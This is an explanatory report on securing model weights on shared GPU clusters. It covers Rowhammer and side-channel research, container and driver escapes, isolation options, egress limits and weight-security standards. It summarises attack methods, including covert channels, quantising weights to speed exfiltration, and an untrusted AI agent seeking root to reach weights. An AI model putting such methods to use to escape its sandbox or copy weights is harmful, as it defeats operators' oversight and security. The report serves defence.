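NVIDIA's most powerful data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips beside the processor. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports no bit flips in an A100 with HBM2e memory, and GPUThor produced none in an A30 with HBM2. GPUThor also failed on the A10, L4 and L40, data-centre cards with GDDR6. None of the four vulnerable cards is on gVisor's list of supported GPUs.

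These results are encouraging but don't prove the cards are immune. GPUThor tested only 1 GB of memory on each of the additional cards, and it developed its method on chips whose defences may differ from theirs. GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte also made the A6000 look much safer than it was.

Similar disturbances can occur in HBM. Olgun and colleagues studied Rowhammer in HBM2 chips in 2023. Yuksel and colleagues found a related effect in all four HBM2 chips they tested for *ColumnDisturb* (2025). They measured it over one to four seconds, far longer than the usual time between refreshes, so their test was not an attack on a working GPU.

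Some newer cards have extra protection. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. The A100 and later server GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, making it harder to crash other users' jobs. But Lin and colleagues warn that a triple flip could still corrupt data silently on these cards. The warning applies only if someone finds a way to cause such flips on them, but it may be why some news reports described the A100 as vulnerable.

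It is also unclear whether the GPUBreach attack would work across the hardware partitions of Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) or in confidential computing, since the paper tested neither. It does rule out time-sliced vGPUs, which turn off the unified memory that the attack needs. Ordinary CUDA containers usually have access to unified memory, and nvproxy supports it.

Giving one customer the whole machine protects other customers but not the host. An untrusted package or AI agent on that machine can still try to gain root and access any weights or credentials stored there. The researchers' attack with ECC on assumed a single tenant, because the driver's memory allocation is easier to predict when nobody else is using the card. PCI passthrough should limit the GPUBreach route to the guest's kernel.

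### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU program may also be able to read data that an earlier program left in memory. Lee and colleagues recovered traces of web pages from GPU memory in 2014. Sorensen and Khlaaf's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that a program could eavesdrop on a language model's answers by reading local memory, a small, fast working area inside the GPU that some cards didn't clear between programs. The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers did not find it on NVIDIA's cards, so it is mainly a historical warning for operators of NVIDIA servers.

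Clearing memory protects data after a job has finished with it, but not while the job is using it. In one GPUBreach experiment, the attacker stole private keys from a program that used NVIDIA's cryptography library. The program's pages contained only zeros afterwards, so the attacker had to read the right page during the about 0.6 milliseconds that each key was in memory, and succeeded in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Model weights are a much easier target because an inference server keeps them in memory for as long as it runs.

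### Side channels between GPU jobs

A side channel reveals information through a program's effects on shared hardware, such as small delays. Suppose two jobs share a cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker fills the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long that data takes to read again. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other job has used. A command filter won't block this attack because every read is legitimate.

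GPUThor used a side channel to find errors that ECC had corrected. A test program took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5 when the GPU corrected an error during the run, because the GPU also had to report the correction to the driver. The attacker could therefore detect corrections just by timing its own program.

Other researchers have used side channels to spy on machine-learning jobs. *Leaky DNN* (2020) exploited the way a GPU switches between programs, and *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) worked across several GPUs in one server. Both attacks revealed features of a model's design, such as the number or size of its layers, but not a full set of weights, although Lin and colleagues describe both as leaking model parameters. A company might want to keep its design secret too, but a thief who learned it would still have to train the model.

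Separating jobs more carefully doesn't remove every channel between them. Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that programs in different MIG partitions could signal to each other through a shared cache of address translations. This covert channel needs a cooperating program on each side, so it is more useful for smuggling data out than for spying on a stranger's job. *NVBleed* (2025) found side channels in the links between NVIDIA GPUs, so even jobs on different cards may measurably affect each other.

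ECC and the IOMMU don't prevent this kind of spying, because the attacker neither corrupts memory nor reads addresses it isn't allowed to use. NVIDIA's advice to review how users share GPUs is more relevant, since a side channel depends on shared hardware. One Rowhammer defence may even create a new channel, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used the extra refreshes that protect some GPU memory to send hidden signals between programs. Gu and colleagues (2025) showed that details of the messages between a CPU and a GPU can leak information despite the encryption used in confidential computing.

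## How should untrusted GPU jobs be run near protected model weights?

An untrusted GPU job that doesn't need the weights should run on a separate machine that holds neither the weights nor any credentials for them. In the other common arrangements, a single flaw can give the job access to the weights, although a virtual machine with its own GPU has far fewer such flaws than a container. A job that has to compute on the weights can read them without exploiting anything, so it needs different safeguards.

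Suppose a researcher wants to train a small image classifier. The training script needs one GPU for six hours and installs 60 packages that nobody has reviewed, and an attacker has tampered with one of them. Each server in the cluster has eight data-centre GPUs. The cluster's storage holds 140 GB of weights for the organisation's best language model. The script isn't allowed to read the weights, but other jobs are, so most of the servers have a key to that storage.

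### Four places to run the script

The table shows what the tampered package could reach by exploiting a single flaw.

| Where the script runs | Toolkit flaw | Driver flaw | Hypervisor flaw | Hardware flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host and weights | Host and weights | No hypervisor | Other jobs on the card, possibly the host |
| gVisor with nvproxy | Host and weights | Host and weights, if nvproxy permits the commands | No hypervisor | Other jobs on the card, possibly the host |
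| Virtual machine with its own GPU | Guest | Guest | Host and weights | Guest, possibly the card's next user |
| Separate machine without weights or keys | That machine | That machine | That machine | That machine, possibly its next user |

An ordinary container is the most convenient choice. The script runs at full speed, other jobs can use the remaining seven GPUs, and the staff have nothing new to learn. But a driver flaw gives the package control of the host's kernel and access to the storage key. Wiz advises against relying on containers alone, especially when several customers share a system, and recommends at least one strong barrier such as virtualisation. Its researchers had already shown that similar container escapes exposed customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that sell computing for AI.

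gVisor leaves the toolkit exposed, but it blocks some driver flaws and many Linux flaws, and a criminal who tampers with a public package may be more likely to try a known Linux exploit than a new NVIDIA one. A six-hour training run should lose little speed, though reading millions of small image files could slow it down. Since gVisor's developers publish no figures, the operator should run the same script both ways for ten minutes and compare. No GPUs stand idle, but the staff have to keep gVisor and the driver on matching versions and deal with programs that need unsupported commands. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it used gVisor for higher-risk tasks on its research clusters, alongside separate controls on access to the weights.

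A script in a virtual machine computes at nearly full speed, but it has to wait for the guest to start and occupies a whole GPU. Staff also have to maintain guest images and check the server's IOMMU and boot settings, which is more work than running gVisor if the organisation doesn't already use virtual machines.

Even if the package takes over the whole separate machine, it does not get the weights. The attacker gets the training images, the script and a GPU server to misuse. Copying 500 GB of images to the machine would take about seven minutes over a 10-gigabit link, after which the script runs at full speed.

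The main drawback is idle hardware. If the script uses one GPU but has an eight-GPU server to itself for six hours, the other seven sit idle for a total of 42 GPU-hours. The operator could buy smaller servers for untrusted work or rent a machine by the hour in a cloud account that has no access to the weights. Several untrusted jobs could also share the server, each in its own virtual machine. A hypervisor flaw would then expose those jobs to each other but would not expose the weights.

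### How separate the machine has to be

A server in the same Kubernetes cluster as the protected weights is not fully separate from them, even if none are on its disk. It has credentials for the cluster's control system and receives the passwords and keys of any job scheduled on it. If the scheduler runs a trusted job that loads the language model while the server is idle, the server receives a key to the weights. A separate cluster with its own accounts avoids this, but it is a second system to maintain.

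The network for managing servers needs the same attention. At NHN Cloud, the attackers may have reached the hypervisors through a management tool. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends isolating management networks, restricting access to these controllers and treating the whole management system as a highest-privilege network. It recommends similar care for the storage that holds checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training.

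An attacker can also reach the weights through a job's results. The script saves the trained classifier to a file, which the researcher opens on a workstation with access to the weights. If the file uses Python's Pickle format, opening it can run the attacker's code on that workstation. The operator should accept only formats that store plain numbers, or have the researcher open the results on another untrusted machine.

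### Jobs that compute on the weights

Suppose the researcher now wants to fine-tune the 140 GB language model, or train it further on new data. The script has to load the weights into GPU memory. The tampered package runs in the same process, so it can copy them with the ordinary commands that training uses. In this case, a virtual machine or a separate server doesn't protect the weights, though it still protects everything else.

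The researcher can often work with the model without running their own code on the weights. The operator can load the model into a service that runs only reviewed code, and the researcher's script can send it questions from the separate machine. Fine-tuning can work the same way, with the operator's program training the model using the researcher's data and settings. The service needs careful protection because it accepts input from untrusted programs. It should also limit the number of questions, since a script could collect millions of answers for training an imitation of the model.

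Some research needs new code to run directly on the weights. Reviewing the packages and removing the job's internet access both help, but the results still have to leave the system. The operator can slow theft by limiting how much data leaves. At 2 GB a day, copying out 140 GB of weights would take 70 days. If those weights are 16-bit numbers, an attacker could round them to four bits each, which often leaves a usable model, and finish in 17.5 days. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights, because weights are much larger than most legitimate traffic.

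Such a limit has to cover all of a researcher's jobs together, or an attacker could copy out the weights in parts across several jobs. It also rules out downloading a fully fine-tuned model, which is as large as the original, so the researcher would have to use the new model inside the protected system.

### What the researcher may choose

The operator can keep the package away from the toolkit by having a central service build and sign a standard image from reviewed packages, and configuring the cluster to refuse all other images. The script installs its 60 unreviewed packages in a temporary directory after the container has started and the toolkit's hooks have finished. This adds a few minutes to each job. The operator shouldn't save the running container as a new image, because the toolkit would process the attacker's files when that image is started.

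Package installers often run their own code, so the build service should have no key to the weights. The service also needs enough staff, because researchers who wait two weeks for a new library will look for a way around it.

A central image offers less protection if users can still choose how it starts. The job form can accept only a script, a GPU count and a time limit, and the cluster can reject everything else, including extra hooks, other runtimes, privileged mode, host directories and unapproved environment variables. The July 2025 toolkit flaw depended on an environment variable, and in some configurations a variable also determines which GPUs a container receives.

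Administrators also need to keep control of these settings for emergencies. For example, Wiz described how operators who couldn't immediately install the July 2025 fix could disable the vulnerable hook in the toolkit's configuration.

### One tenant at a time

Giving each tenant a whole machine protects other tenants but not the weights, because the host may still have the storage key. A tenant might be a single researcher or a team whose members already share all their data.

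The operator also has to clean the machine before the next tenant arrives:

1. End every process and delete the container or virtual machine, together with its temporary storage.
2. Reset the GPU, which also discards what the job left in its memory, and check the card's record of memory errors for signs of a Rowhammer attack.
3. Compare the firmware on the card and the BMC with the expected versions.
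4. Reinstall the host's operating system from a trusted copy if the job could have taken over its kernel.

The last step takes longest, but skipping it could let the tampered package leave a program on the disk that waits for a more valuable job. Cyber Security News (2026), in an article promoting a firmware-monitoring product, also recommends checking BMC firmware between tenants. The advice is sound even without the product, but an attacker who controls a chip's firmware may be able to make it report the wrong version. A signed report from the hardware is better evidence where the server supports one.

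### Replacing the driver on a busy cluster

Administrators usually drain a server before they replace its driver. The scheduler stops sending it jobs, and the existing jobs finish or move elsewhere. The administrator then updates the driver, runs a short test and returns the server to use. NVIDIA's GPU Operator can automate much of this on Kubernetes.

Suppose the cluster has 100 servers and the operator updates five at a time, taking half an hour for each group. If jobs stop on request, the whole update takes ten hours. If the operator waits for them to finish, a training run with three weeks left keeps the flawed driver in use for those three weeks.

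Regular checkpoints limit the work lost when the operator stops a run. A run that saves its progress every hour loses half an hour of work on average, or 32 GPU-hours on 64 GPUs. The operator could require untrusted jobs to save their progress and stop within a day of a request.

Servers that run untrusted code should get the patched driver first, even if the most important training runs are elsewhere. Until they have it, the safest course is to stop accepting untrusted jobs on any host that has a key to the weights.

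Virtual machines make driver updates easier. The operator installs the new driver in the guest image, and every new job starts with it, although guests already running keep the old one. Updating the hypervisor is harder, because a guest with its own physical GPU is difficult to move to another server while it runs.

### Official guidance on protecting weights

In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels that much of the published guidance refers to. They recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems with restricted access. In the example, that would mean removing the storage key from most of the cluster's servers, which would help under all four arrangements.

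The levels are defined by the attackers that the defences should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to a state that makes the theft a top priority at level 5. The security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. A GPU sandbox addresses only some of them and would not protect against a bribed administrator.

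In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker associates level 3 with cybercrime groups and insiders. The speaker personally estimated that most leading AI labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. This is hard to check because the labs don't publish it. If the estimate was right, a lab that ran unreviewed packages next to its weights at the time would have had little safety margin against a capable criminal group.

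Standards bodies have begun to address GPUs directly. A draft from NIST, the US standards agency, lists threats from other tenants, compromised firmware and vulnerable AI chips, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that ETSI, the European standards body, includes the isolation of AI chips among the core security services for AI computing platforms. Driver flaws have let programs escape ordinary GPU containers so often that an operator would have trouble defending such a container as sufficient under either document.

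In mid-2026 there was still no single standard to follow. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included a level 3 standard from RAND, a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a level 5 proposal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) had published a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, two months earlier.

### Attempts to make the driver less dangerous

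The four arrangements use NVIDIA's driver unmodified and differ in what they put around it. Three projects try to change the driver itself, either by removing its privileges or by rewriting it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

| Project | What it could prevent | What it leaves | Ready for production CUDA work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-space driver, with or without CHERI | Control of the kernel through most driver flaws | Data in GPU buffers, flaws in the remaining kernel code | No |
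| Nova | Many memory errors in the kernel driver | Firmware flaws, mistaken permissions | No |
| nvdriver | Some memory errors in the kernel driver | Firmware flaws, remaining C code, errors in new code | No, though it runs some CUDA programs |

Metzger and colleagues moved a GPU driver out of the kernel and into an ordinary process. A driver that controls the GPU's page tables could use the card to read any memory, so they left the page tables to a small kernel component, which adds entries only for memory that belongs to GPU buffers. In a second version, they used CHERI to let the driver and its client programs safely share one address space, which speeds up communication between them.

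In the computing benchmarks, the first version added 7.9% to running time on average and 48.2% at worst. With CHERI, the increases were 6% and 36.6%. The added time is roughly the number of tasks the program submits to the GPU multiplied by the extra delay for each. If 10,000 submissions each took 50 microseconds longer, they would add half a second, which is 10% of a five-second run but 1% of a 50-second one. The two slowest benchmarks submitted many short tasks and waited for each to finish.

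A similar design might add less overhead on NVIDIA hardware, because CUDA programs usually submit work without involving the kernel driver. Metzger and colleagues didn't test this. They used an Arm Mali GPU in Morello, a research prototype and the only CHERI system with a GPU, and rewrote the computing benchmarks for OpenGL, a graphics interface. The version without CHERI should work on conventional processors, but someone would have to adapt NVIDIA's much larger driver to it.

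The original Mali driver had 3,209 lines of code in the kernel. The new framework, the interpreter for interrupt handlers and the page-table component total 4,511 lines, so the kernel gained code for this small driver. The change makes more sense for a driver with a million lines, particularly as several drivers could share most of the new code. Even then, weights in GPU memory would probably remain at risk.

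Nova is a Rust driver for NVIDIA cards from the Turing generation onwards, and its developers are building it as part of Linux. Rust should catch mistakes like those Quarkslab found. It makes programmers handle missing values explicitly, and safe Rust code can't keep a reference to a thread's stack after the thread has ended. Rust also checks array bounds, so a forged message like the one in GPUBreach would be more likely to crash the driver than to overwrite kernel memory. Drivers still need some "unsafe" code, in which the programmer is responsible for some of this safety, and Rust doesn't detect missing permission checks.

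Nova moves much of the driver's complexity into NVIDIA's firmware on the card, according to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* page. Nova-Core, the part that talks to the hardware, can also create virtual GPUs for guests while keeping the host software small. That would be a useful improvement on today's vGPU manager, which has had several serious flaws. But the closed firmware would still manage every job's GPU memory, and a flaw in it could expose the weights without touching the host's kernel.

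Nova isn't finished. 快科技's *开源GPU驱动再进一步！英伟达Nova大幅更新* (2026), a Chinese news report, described new code for Hopper and Blackwell cards in August. Krummrich and Hubbard's October conference talk, *Nova* (2026), described the driver as still in development. In November, Maldonado's *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova* (2026) reported that part of the vGPU code would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest would come no earlier than 7.6. NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are written for nvidia.ko, and CUDA support was a topic for discussion at a Nova workshop at the Linux Plumbers Conference, so the researcher's script can't rely on Nova yet.

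By contrast, the unofficial nvdriver already runs CUDA programs. Its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer NVIDIA's driver and wrote a replacement for nvidia.ko, mostly in Rust. According to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), they report that PyTorch works unmodified. Version 0.2, released on 1 December, moved more of the memory management from C to Rust.

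The project mainly aims to remove limits that NVIDIA places on its cards, such as restrictions on direct communication between consumer GPUs. Containing hostile programs is a different goal, and more direct access between devices could make it harder. Langner (2026) reports in *nvdriver* that the firmware and CUDA libraries still come from NVIDIA. One user had crashes and unusable results with the faster memory setting used for the project's best benchmarks, though the card was stable at normal speed. The developer told another user that the driver wasn't ready for everyday use. An operator who installed it now would expose a kernel module first released on 29 November to 60 unreviewed packages.
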